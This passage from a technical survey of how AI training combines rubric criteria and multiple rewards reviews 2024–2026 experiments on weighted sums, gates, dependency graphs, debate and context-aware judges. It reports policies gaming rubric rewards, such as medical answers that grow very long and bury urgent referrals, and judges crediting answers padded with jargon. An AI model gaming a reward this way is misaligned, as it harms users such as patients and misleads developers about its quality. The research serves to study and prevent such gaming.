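To test the measure, they trained 20 experts on Reddit comparisons. For each expert, they ranked the comparisons separately by the expert's weight, score difference, and contribution. They then checked how often the expert and the full model preferred the same answer in the top-ranked comparisons. The two agreed 77.9% of the time with the ranking by weight, 85.6% by score difference, and 93.4% by contribution.

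Weights are clearly an incomplete explanation, but the test itself favors contributions to some extent. A large contribution pushes the total toward the answer the expert prefers, so agreement is likely. The researchers also ran a stricter check, removing the expert to see whether the full model changed its choice. It did in only about 8% of the top-ranked comparisons, whichever measure they used. In the rest, the other experts produced the same choice without it, so calling any one expert the reason for that choice would be misleading.

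A language model also wrote a description of each expert based on the ten comparisons to which that expert contributed most. On new comparisons, the correlation between how well the description applied and how much the expert contributed was 0.42 for the Reddit data and 0.36 for a larger dataset, compared with 0.34 and 0.26 for the earlier method based on weights. The new descriptions are better, but they still leave out much of what the experts do. Wang, Mu and colleagues caution that the experts may not correspond to meaningful considerations at all.

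### Adding the missing interactions

Separate scores make it simple to add interactions explicitly. A developer could multiply the accuracy score by the reassurance score and give the product its own weight. Go and colleagues' 14 features form 91 pairs, so a model with every feature and every pair would have 105 weights. The 20,000 examples they sampled from each dataset would be enough to estimate these weights, provided that the features vary independently often enough. None of these experiments included such products, so whether they would improve judgments of tradeoffs remains untested there.

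## Training experiments with written criteria and rules for combining them

Developers can also write the considerations down and have a language model check each answer against them. Written criteria are easier to interpret than learned attribute scores because anyone can read them. But developers still have to choose a rule for combining them. In several experiments from 2026, researchers kept the criteria fixed and changed only this rule, which directly tests whether the rule affects what a policy learns.

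### From a list of criteria to a reward

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer, usually with a weight for each. It typically applies to a single prompt, unlike the general principles that some companies publish. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, but language models write many of the rubrics used in training. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several models propose criteria for each question about an image, then merged the proposals and kept the criteria that most of the models had included.

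Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. A language model acting as the judge checks each answer against each criterion, typically recording 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.
3. A formula turns these verdicts into one reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the answers that beat the average for that prompt more likely.

The most common formula is a weighted average:

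reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all positive criteria

A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, so an answer with that fault loses points.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues called this formula explicit aggregation and compared it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer one score. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues argued for a related method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025). In *Focal Reward* (2026), Huang, Zhao and colleagues tested a version of these methods in which GPT-4o assigned the weights. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.8 to 43.3 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 54.4 to 66.4 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

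### When minor criteria outweigh a critical one

A weighted average is compensatory, meaning that an answer can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting less important ones. Suppose a rubric for the chest-pain question has one critical criterion, that the answer tells the patient to see a doctor promptly, with a weight of 5. Three minor criteria have a weight of 2 each: a word of reassurance, advice to keep a record of the pain, and a tip about diet. The weights add up to 11. An answer that meets only the minor criteria scores 6/11, or 0.55, and one that meets only the critical criterion scores 5/11, or 0.45, so training would favor the answer that doesn't tell the patient to see a doctor promptly.

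Raising the critical weight to 7 reverses the order, with scores of 6/13 and 7/13. But the right weight depends on the number of minor criteria, and with ten it would have to exceed 20. Even with a larger weight, a policy that can't yet identify dangerous chest pain can still earn points with diet tips, because each tip is worth the same whether or not the medical advice is sound.

### Higher scores and worse answers

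Policies do learn to exploit this. For *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical prompts, using the weighted average as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each prompt, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers held out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

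Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. In a retrained version, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 training steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

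Besides the physicians' criteria, comparisons by two language models also give evidence of decline. Without seeing any rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers 66% and 94% of the time. The two judges disagree about how much worse the trained answers are, and no clinician rated them. A developer who tracked only coverage would have seen steady improvement despite this evidence of decline.

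To find the cause, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the rewards. Naming a relevant medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it. A policy could therefore get a higher reward by omitting the key recommendation and mentioning a few more medical terms.

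The researchers also tried other remedies. Halving the limit on answer length made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness only reached 27.1. Changing the weights left it at 25.3. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model helped only by preventing the policy from learning much. Training the model to imitate the dataset's example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training data did not cause the problem.

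Changing the aggregation rule helped more. Implicit aggregation of the same criteria, with identical wording, gave an appropriateness of 36.7, and sorting them into groups that must be met together gave 34.9. These changes recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so the weighted sum explains a substantial part of it.

The effect also varies by subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. In medicine, the policy could earn points just by mentioning something, while many of the science criteria required a derivation. The researchers could not explain the improvement in writing.

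### Making some criteria necessary

The simplest alternative is a gate, which Yu and colleagues used. They divided the criteria into essential and additional ones and set

reward = gate × weighted sum

The gate is 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, and 1 otherwise. In the chest-pain rubric, the answer that fails the critical criterion would score 0 instead of 6/11, and the answer that meets only that criterion would still score 5/11.

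Yu and colleagues trained a vision-language model on three datasets and compared their method with rewarding correct final answers alone. With their method, the average score on 15 benchmarks was 77.7 instead of 76.4 for the first dataset, 78.1 instead of 76.4 for the second, and 78.2 instead of 77.4 for the third. Their method changed the criteria, the judging and the gate together, so these comparisons don't show how much the gate contributed.

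A gate requires someone to label the essential criteria. The main method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead divides the rubric into two to five groups and gives credit only for complete groups:

reward = total weight of the complete groups / total weight of all groups

For medical questions, the groups of criteria follow the stages of a consultation: ruling out emergencies, investigating the symptoms, and deciding what the patient should do next. Each group also has a clause that cancels its credit if the answer fails in a specific way, such as by delaying urgent care.

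Under this rule, the value of meeting one criterion depends on the others in its group. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets two of them 90% and 80% of the time. If these events are independent, meeting the third criterion is worth 72% of the group's weight on average. If the policy meets the first two only 20% of the time each, meeting the third is worth 4%. The policy gains most by completing a group it already nearly satisfies, and very little by adding isolated facts.

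With groups and failure clauses, appropriateness was 36.8 and coverage was 35.0, both better than with the weighted sum. For a model with 8 billion parameters, appropriateness was 45.8 instead of 29.5. The new policy's reply to the message about the baby's fever was 5,300 characters long and met both criteria. But the smaller model's appropriateness was still far below the 54.1 it had before training. The groups' scores are still added together, so the policy can make up for an incomplete group by completing another, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

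Dependencies can also connect individual criteria. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, had a language model draw a graph for each rubric. A link in the graph means that one criterion should count fully only if another is met. For instance, an answer should get less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical warning should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. With one prerequisite, the formula is

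adjusted score = judge's score × (p + (1 − p) × retention)

where p is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, between 0 and 1. Retention is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all. If an answer fully meets the criterion about evidence but scores 0.5 on a strong prerequisite, it gets 60% of the credit. A criterion with several prerequisites is multiplied by one such factor for each. The rule then takes the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

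Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical, writing and legal tasks. Its average score was 66.4 with a plain weighted sum and 72.6 with the graph. The gain depended on the specific links. On the medical benchmark, the model scored 62.9 with the real graph, 56.7 with the plain sum and 55.8 with the graph's links randomly rearranged. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred those from the policy trained with the graph in 73% of the non-tied cases.

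Lv and colleagues got much of this gain without a new formula. When they wrote the same conditions into the criteria ("uses evidence, provided that the facts are correct") and kept the plain sum, the average for two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the graph. This is an example of the philosophers' redescription, in which a sum can represent an interaction if one of its terms already contains it.

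### Compromises that no weights can select

Weighted sums have another limitation, which has nothing to do with missing a critical requirement. Suppose a friend asks for an opinion of a weak first novel, and three replies have these scores:

| Reply | Honesty | Tact |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt review | 10 | 0 |
| Flattery | 0 | 10 |
| Careful review | 4 | 4 |

Let w be the weight on honesty and 1 − w the weight on tact. The blunt review scores 10w, the flattery scores 10(1 − w), and the careful review always scores 4. The higher of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the careful review. Yet many people would choose it, and neither extreme is better on both qualities. If the careful review scored 6 on each quality, any weight on honesty between 40% and 60% would select it. In general, no choice of weights selects a compromise that falls below the straight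 line joining the extremes.

Better average scores don't justify using a weighted sum here, because each friend receives only one reply. A policy that wrote blunt reviews half the time and flattery half the time would average 5 on both qualities, which beats the careful review, but every reply would be either cruel or dishonest.

Multiplying the scores would select the careful review, with 16 against 0 for each extreme. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used a version of this idea for reward models trained on comparisons. For each quality, they chose a reference score that counts as good enough and set

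reward = sum over qualities of log σ(score − reference)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the chance that an annotator would prefer the answer to the reference on that quality. Adding the logarithms of these chances is equivalent to multiplying the chances. If the judgments are independent, the product is the chance that the answer is good on every quality, so the sum acts like a logical "and".

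In the paper's example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The ordinary scores add up to about 4.4 for both answers, so an equally weighted sum rates them the same. The chances of being good on both qualities are 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second, so the new rule favors the first, more balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

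Wang and colleagues tested the rule by training a small Google model to be both helpful and harmless, and compared the rule with the best of nine weighted sums. The rule more often produced answers that improved on both qualities, however far they let the policy drift from its starting point, while the weighted sum tended to produce answers that did well on one quality and badly on the other. At high levels of drift, part of the benefit came from discouraging over-optimization, since the logarithm makes further gains on an already excellent score count for almost nothing.

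### Which interactions each rule can express

The table shows how these rules differ in the chest-pain example. Accuracy is worth 2 points and reassurance 1, before any division by the total weight. For the logical "and", each reply has a 90% chance of being good on a quality it has and a 10% chance on one it lacks.

| Rule | Neither | Accurate only | Accurate and reassuring | Reassuring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
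| True value | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gate, with accuracy essential | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| One group containing both | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Graph, with accuracy a strong prerequisite for reassurance | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Logical "and" (chance of both) | 1% | 9% | 81% | 9% |
| Weighted sum with a penalty of 2 for false reassurance | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The gate and the graph can express conditions, such as counting reassurance fully only if the reply is accurate. A group can require several qualities to be present together, but putting accuracy and reassurance in one group means that an accurate but blunt reply scores no higher than an empty one. The logical "and" suits this case least because it still adds one term for each quality. Reassurance therefore raises the score by the same amount whether or not the reply is accurate, and a reassuring but false reply scores higher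 than an empty one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can't in general be used to tell whether an answer is good on everything, because that may depend on how the qualities interact.

Only the added penalty ranks the false comfort below the empty reply. The other rules can cancel the credit for reassurance, but they can't penalize it. Lv and colleagues state this limit for their graph, in which a failed prerequisite can only weaken another criterion. Their graph also can't represent criteria that substitute for or exclude each other.

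The penalty works because someone anticipated false reassurance and wrote a criterion for it. Even then, some versions of the weighted average raise negative totals to zero, so the falsely reassuring reply would tie with the empty one. Implicit aggregation could in principle handle any interaction, since the judge can consider the answer as a whole. But developers then can't inspect the rule the judge uses to combine the criteria.

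### The cost of strict rules

Strict rules often perform worse than weighted sums on general benchmarks. Huang and colleagues compared several rules on three Qwen models. Under the veto rule, failing certain criteria overrides the rest of the score, and the minimum-score rule emphasizes the criterion on which each answer scores lowest. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B |
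|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Weights from GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Adaptive weights, starting from equal | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

Lv and colleagues found the same thing when they replaced the partial reductions in their graph with all-or-nothing gates. The average fell to 64.0, below the 66.4 from the plain sum.

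One reason is that training compares several answers to the same prompt, and under a strict rule they can all fail the gate and score 0, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards. Appropriateness was still 36.9, but coverage was lower than with several groups.

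Judges' mistakes also matter more when an answer must meet every criterion in a group to receive credit. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time, independently, an answer that meets all ten criteria in a group would receive credit only about 60% of the time. In 300 cases that people had labeled, Lv and colleagues' graph preserved 65% of the dependent credit that answers deserved, while the all-or-nothing version preserved only 23%.

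These results don't show that weighted sums are better for avoiding serious errors. The benchmarks mostly measure overall answer quality, so a rule that prevented a few dangerous answers but made the rest worse would score poorly. All-or-nothing credit may not be why grouping helps. When the judge could give partial credit for each group, appropriateness was 36.3, practically the same as with all-or-nothing credit. The benefit seems to come from judging related criteria together instead of rewarding each one separately.

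Huang and colleagues' adaptive weights keep the sum but change the weights during training:

new weight ∝ original weight × (1 − current satisfaction)²

Current satisfaction is the average score on a criterion, weighted toward the answers with the highest rewards. If the best answers already score 90% on including a diet tip but only 50% on recognizing an emergency, the second criterion gets 25 times as much weight as the first, relative to their original weights. The policy therefore gains little from improving on criteria it already meets well, which makes it harder to compensate for a difficult criterion with easy ones. But adaptive weights, like prompt-dependent ones, can't represent an interaction between criteria within an answer.

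### When the judge changes the weights

Even equal weights may not give criteria equal influence. Some judges report a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, and they are more confident about some criteria than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't.

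Suppose a judge's gain is 30 for "uses headings", 10 for "gives the correct dose" and 10 for "says when to see a doctor", and an answer gets 0 for any criterion it fails. An answer that only uses headings totals 30, while one that gives the correct dose and says when to see a doctor totals 20. The answer with headings scores higher even though it meets fewer criteria and the criteria are nominally equal.

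Fan and colleagues show that the difference between two answers' rewards has exactly three parts:

reward difference = base signal + effect of unequal gains + noise

The base signal depends only on how many more criteria one answer meets than the other. With a Mistral model as the judge, the ranking was right for 99.00% of pairs when the unequal gains favored the better answer, and for 86.44% when they favored the worse one.

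Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse. The share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the true labels to calculate the gains. Rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies the noise in its scores. Limiting extreme scores instead raised the share from 75.3% to 77.2%. For each set of answers, the researchers estimated a typical low score and a typical high score, then moved any score outside this range to the nearest end. When they trained a policy on the limited scores, it scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for training on the original scores and 43.3 before training.

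This method makes the sum more reliable, but it doesn't let criteria interact. The ranking test couldn't have shown a benefit from interactions, because the better answer in that test was by definition the one that met more criteria.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. *RAR²* (2026) reports that when a judge checked the same answers repeatedly, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. The researchers kept a criterion only if differences between answers probably accounted for at least half of the variation in the judge's average verdicts. This raised the scores of two policies by an average of 3.1 and 3.7 points compared with keeping every criterion and averaging the repeated verdicts. However, making the judge always choose its most probable output made its verdicts more stable but reduced its agreement with experts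 by more than 15%.

A policy can exploit both a bad formula and a judge's mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested their judge on answers designed to earn credit without giving the correct answer, for example by describing it in impressive jargon. The judge wrongly gave credit in 18.0% of its checks on these answers when the image and correct values were hidden from it, and in 22.4% when it could see them. Without that information, the judge had to find the answer in the policy's text and couldn't fill in a missing one. Hiding the information helps with criteria that a program can check, but not with deciding how to weigh criteria against each other.

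### Training on rewards that conflict

Other researchers keep several rewards separate for longer and deal with conflicts between them during training. For each reward, they measure how far an answer is above or below the average for its prompt. Suppose an answer is 1 unit above average for helpfulness and 0.9 below for safety. Adding these gives 0.1, so the answer affects training almost as little as one that is average on both.

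Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, remove such answers from training. Their strict rule drops every answer that is above average on one reward and below average on another. A milder rule calculates

agreement = |sum of the weighted differences| / sum of their absolute values

and drops an answer if the result is below a threshold. The answer above has an agreement of 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. An answer that is 1 above average on helpfulness and only 0.1 below on safety has 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, so it survives a threshold of 0.8. Prompts for which most answers conflict also have less influence on training.

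The improvements were small. In a test of helpfulness and safety with a Qwen2.5 model, the average score rose from 5.60 to 5.70. The researchers evaluated the answers with the same reward models they had used for training, so the test couldn't reveal over-optimization. In another test, models had to call software tools correctly while writing out long reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter model's correct calls rose from 61.6% to 62.9%, but results varied more than that between runs.

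In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this filtering discards useful answers. Whether an answer counts as conflicting depends on the other answers in the set. Enlarging the set from 4 to 64 answers changed the decision for 16% of answers with two rewards and 27% with three. Among the answers that the strict rule dropped, 23% with two rewards and 27% with three contained exactly the right tool calls.

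Their solution uses Pareto dominance, which holds when one answer is at least as good as another on every reward and better on at least one. A dropped answer may be above average on one reward and below average on another but still dominate some other answer in the set. Nearly nine in ten dropped answers dominated another answer or were dominated by one. Xu and colleagues turned these pairs into comparisons and trained on them in addition to the usual rewards. On a tool-calling benchmark, their method outperformed the earlier methods, including Liu and colleagues' filter, for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

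Both methods avoid tradeoffs instead of settling them. A comparison in which one answer dominates shows that more helpfulness is better when nothing else gets worse, but not how much safety is worth giving up for it. Dropping conflicting answers steers a policy toward answers that are good on every reward. This is sensible when such answers exist, but the policy gets little guidance when every answer involves a sacrifice.

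These tests also used only two or three rewards, and Wang and colleagues used only two. If an answer is equally likely to be above or below average on each reward, independently of the others, it will be above average on all of them or below average on all of them 50% of the time with two rewards and 25% with three. HealthBench rubrics average about 11 criteria, and with 11 separate rewards the figure would be 0.1%. Real criteria are often correlated, which would help, and the milder rule would keep more answers. But nobody has shown that these methods still work when as many considerations conflict as an ordinary medical rubric contains.

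## Experiments that divide the judge's question

A rubric replaces the judge's overall verdict with a formula. Some researchers instead keep the verdict and try to make it easier to reach, for example by telling the judge who is asking, stating what matters most, or having someone else do part of the checking.

### Settling the context first

An annotator who compares a blunt reply about chest pain with a gentle one has to guess who is asking, and that guess becomes hidden context. A frightened patient might need the gentle reply, while a doctor might prefer the blunt one. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into choosing a context and then judging the answers within it.

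They prove that the errors from these two steps put a limit on the total error. Let the gap be the difference in value between two answers. If exactly one context is correct, then

total error ≤ |true gap − estimated gap in the true context| + |estimated gap in the true context − estimated gap in the guessed context|

Suppose the gentle reply is better by 1 point for a patient and worse by 1 point for a doctor, and the reward model estimates these gaps as 0.8 and −1. If a patient is asking but the model assumes a doctor, its estimate is off by 2 points. Misjudging the patient's case accounts for 0.2 points of this error, and assuming the wrong reader accounts for the other 1.8.

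The bound follows from simple algebra and holds for any definition of the contexts, so it doesn't show that dividing the task reduces the total error. If the context is blank, all the error comes from judging. Judging is trivial if the context can include "the preferred response is B", but guessing the context is then as hard as the original problem. The division helps only when the context is easier to work out than the verdict, for instance when one fact about a user settles many comparisons.

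Pitis and colleagues built datasets to test judgment within a context. Each pair of answers comes with two contexts that favor opposite answers. In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One essay covers nutrition and history, which suits a student in a nutrition class, and the other covers sales, which suits a student in a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, and people agreed with the intended choice in at least 95% of a small sample.

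The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the models received a short criterion, a description of the user's situation, or a general instruction to the chatbot. The last condition used a separate dataset, Multifaceted Bench. Without any context, all four models scored between 50% and 52%.

| Model | Criterion | Situation | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
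| The same model, trained on the new data | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

Situations are harder than criteria because the model has to infer which qualities matter. Instructions also have little effect on some models. When the researchers instructed UltraRM, an open reward model, to rate poor answers higher, it still agreed with Chatbot Arena voters 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the instruction.

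When GPT-4 guessed a context for each real comparison from Chatbot Arena, the retrained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could see the voter's choice before writing the context, but a context written that way may simply reveal the choice.

A test with five invented users avoids this problem, because the researchers inferred each user's profile from some choices and used it to predict others. Average accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. A single profile can therefore help predict many choices. But GPT-4 Turbo had made the users' choices by following the profiles, and real people may be less predictable.

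Recorded context, like prompt-dependent weights, helps only with interactions between the user's situation and the answer. For example, a judge who knows that the user is a frightened patient still has to notice if the answer's reassurance is false.

### Stating the priorities

Developers can also tell the judge what matters most. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to read a written principle, use it to reason about several answers, and then score and rank them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 150 principles and tested it on 50 others. On the new principles, the model ordered 81.9% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 71.3% before training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1.

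They then varied the principle while keeping the answers the same, using the hard cases in a benchmark called RM-Bench, where a correct, concise answer is paired with a wrong, detailed one. RewardAnything chose the correct answer 82.5% of the time when the principle was to consider only accuracy, and 81.6% when accuracy came first and length only broke ties. It did much worse when accuracy and length had equal importance.

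The model could evidently tell which answer was correct in most of these cases, so its worse results came largely from how it weighed correctness against length. An ordinary reward model also has to weigh the two, but its training data and base model determine the balance without anyone stating it. An earlier Skywork reward model, one of the leading models of this kind, scored 89.3% on the benchmark's easy cases and 52.6% on the hard ones. It may recognize correct answers and still favor length, but a developer might conclude from the lower score that it can't recognize them.

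The improvement is weaker evidence of good judgment. RM-Bench ranks accuracy above length, so the better principles gave the model the benchmark's grading criteria. The principle that treated the two equally also described the worst responses as short, so a model that followed it would get some hard cases "wrong". The experiment shows that a stated priority can control a verdict, but someone still has to choose the right priority.

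Naming the goals without ranking them, as in "Good responses should be accurate and detailed", sometimes led to worse results than "Good responses are preferred". The most effective wording put correctness first, then detail, then formatting, and added that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one. That last rule resolves the conflict in the hard cases, but a developer can write such a rule only for a conflict they have foreseen.

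Putting accuracy first still wouldn't fix the chest-pain example. The principle would have to be that reassurance counts for a reply when it is true and against it when it is false. Such a principle is easy to write, and a model that reads principles might apply it correctly. But Yu, Zeng and colleagues chose principles to cover content, structure, tone, logic and style, not interactions, so their results don't show how well a model would apply this one.

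### Helping people with hard evaluations

Some answers are hard to judge even when the context and priorities are clear, because checking them takes more time or knowledge than the annotator has. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which developers train AI helpers on narrower evaluation tasks and people use those helpers to judge the harder answer. Someone judging a novel, for example, could get a summary of the plot and reports on the prose and characters. People also train the helpers with feedback, using simpler helpers if necessary.

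Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in the same year. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. The debaters look for the weak points in each other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people. Participants chose which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants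 to start with a false belief about the general topic.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement, though guessing would give 50%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Participants who answered a related question after the debate improved from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could also be due to chance, so it is unclear whether they learned anything that carried over.

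Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance.

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead helped annotators compare answers. Its interface uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones, and links similar claims across the two answers. Annotators can still read the original text, and they still make one overall choice. In a study of 160 people, accuracy was 61.6% with an ordinary interface and 66.3% with the new one, which took 18 seconds longer per comparison. The gain was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, for people who were not fully certain of their choices.

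"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels in Anthropic's dataset, which came from other annotators, so both groups could have missed the same flaw. The study used only ten comparisons, after the researchers removed those that required specialized knowledge. They consider the interface poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style, which depend on the whole text.

Help of this kind can also fail because people defer to a helper that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who could see an AI system's output and knew it was mostly but not always correct. Giving them useful additional help proved difficult.

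### Questions of fact and questions of value

Most of these experiments used questions of fact, because researchers can check whether the judge answered them correctly. For example, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which also included a debate condition, had people rate the factual accuracy of statements. Shi and colleagues came closer to a question of value with their comparisons of helpfulness, but they didn't choose cases in which considerations interact.

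Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did test debate on questions of value in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They recorded which side each of four language models took when asked directly, then had the models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether general-purpose AI threatens humanity. The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had taken, which fits the assumption behind debate. But a separate AI judge rated their arguments higher in quality when they defended the opposite side. When debaters took turns, the one that spoke second had a significant advantage.

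These results don't show that debate improves moral judgment. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku rather than a person, and the questions had no agreed answers to check its verdicts against. The researchers also started with 300 questions and dropped every one that any model answered differently after it was reworded. This probably removed many of the closest conflicts, where a judge would need the most help.

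Even without agreed answers, researchers could check whether reading a debate makes people's verdicts more stable. Debate may work well when considerations interact, because a debater can point out that a reassuring reply is false and explain why the falsehood makes the reassurance harmful. None of the experiments here tested this.

### Asking which values fit a situation

People express their values indirectly when they choose between answers. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people about those values directly. Their method produces a moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in particular situations.

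They tested it with 500 people chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking about the weapons used in the January 6 riot. The procedure had three steps:

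1. A GPT-4 chatbot asked what the reply should take into account. If a participant offered a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" listing those things.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
3. If a majority agreed, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second for that kind of situation.

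The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, so a value ranked higher when the values linking to it had links from others. "Informed autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion, rose toward the top as the researchers included more participants.

Such links can represent interactions, because a wiser value may explain when one consideration should come before another. Edelman and colleagues later counted such values among their "thick" models. Of the participants, 89% said their own value had ended up in a fair position. The links contained only one small cycle.

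But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect persuasive writing, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. When participants saw values that others had expressed about all three questions, they endorsed those from their own question 38.2% of the time and those from the other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalize. It could also mean that participants barely distinguished between situations, which would be a problem for a method meant to record which values fit which situations.

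Participants never judged the answers that these values would produce. To train a model, developers would have to identify the situation in each conversation, look up the leading value for that situation, and have people or another model rate answers by that value. The 2024 study left this for later work.

### Recording the reasons

A simpler change would be to keep ordinary comparisons and ask annotators to explain them, as Zhou, Chen and He proposed in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (May 2026). Besides the preferred answer, annotators would record why they preferred it, whether the preference depends on the context, whether either answer breaks a firm rule, whether either admits uncertainty, and whether either affects anyone besides the user.

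Their argument for recording context is similar to the earlier point about high stakes. A duty of confidentiality may apply in one conversation and not in another. If the helpfulness and privacy scores are the same in both, no weighted sum of them can reflect that difference.

The paper offers definitions, a formal framework and a plan for building such a system, but it does not test the labels experimentally. The closest evidence comes from the mushroom game, in which naming the important features helped, but participants were applying rules they had just learned.

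The labels would also need to distinguish false reassurance from true reassurance. Otherwise, an annotator could tick "reassurance" both after rejecting the falsely comforting reply and after choosing the kind and accurate one, giving the same reason for opposite judgments.

### Putting the parts back together

An annotator using Shi and colleagues' interface sees the claims and then judges the whole answer, so they can take interactions into account. In a simulation with 50 comparisons, the researchers instead had a language model score each claim separately and added the scores. This was more accurate than scoring whole answers when the simulated annotators were erratic, but its accuracy leveled off as they became more reliable. The researchers attribute the leveling off to counting every claim equally. Filtering the claims by relevance and linking similar ones helped.

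Interactions would cause another problem. In the false comfort, "Get some rest" is reasonable advice for many complaints and could earn credit by itself, but here it is dangerous because the other claim, "It's nothing", is false.

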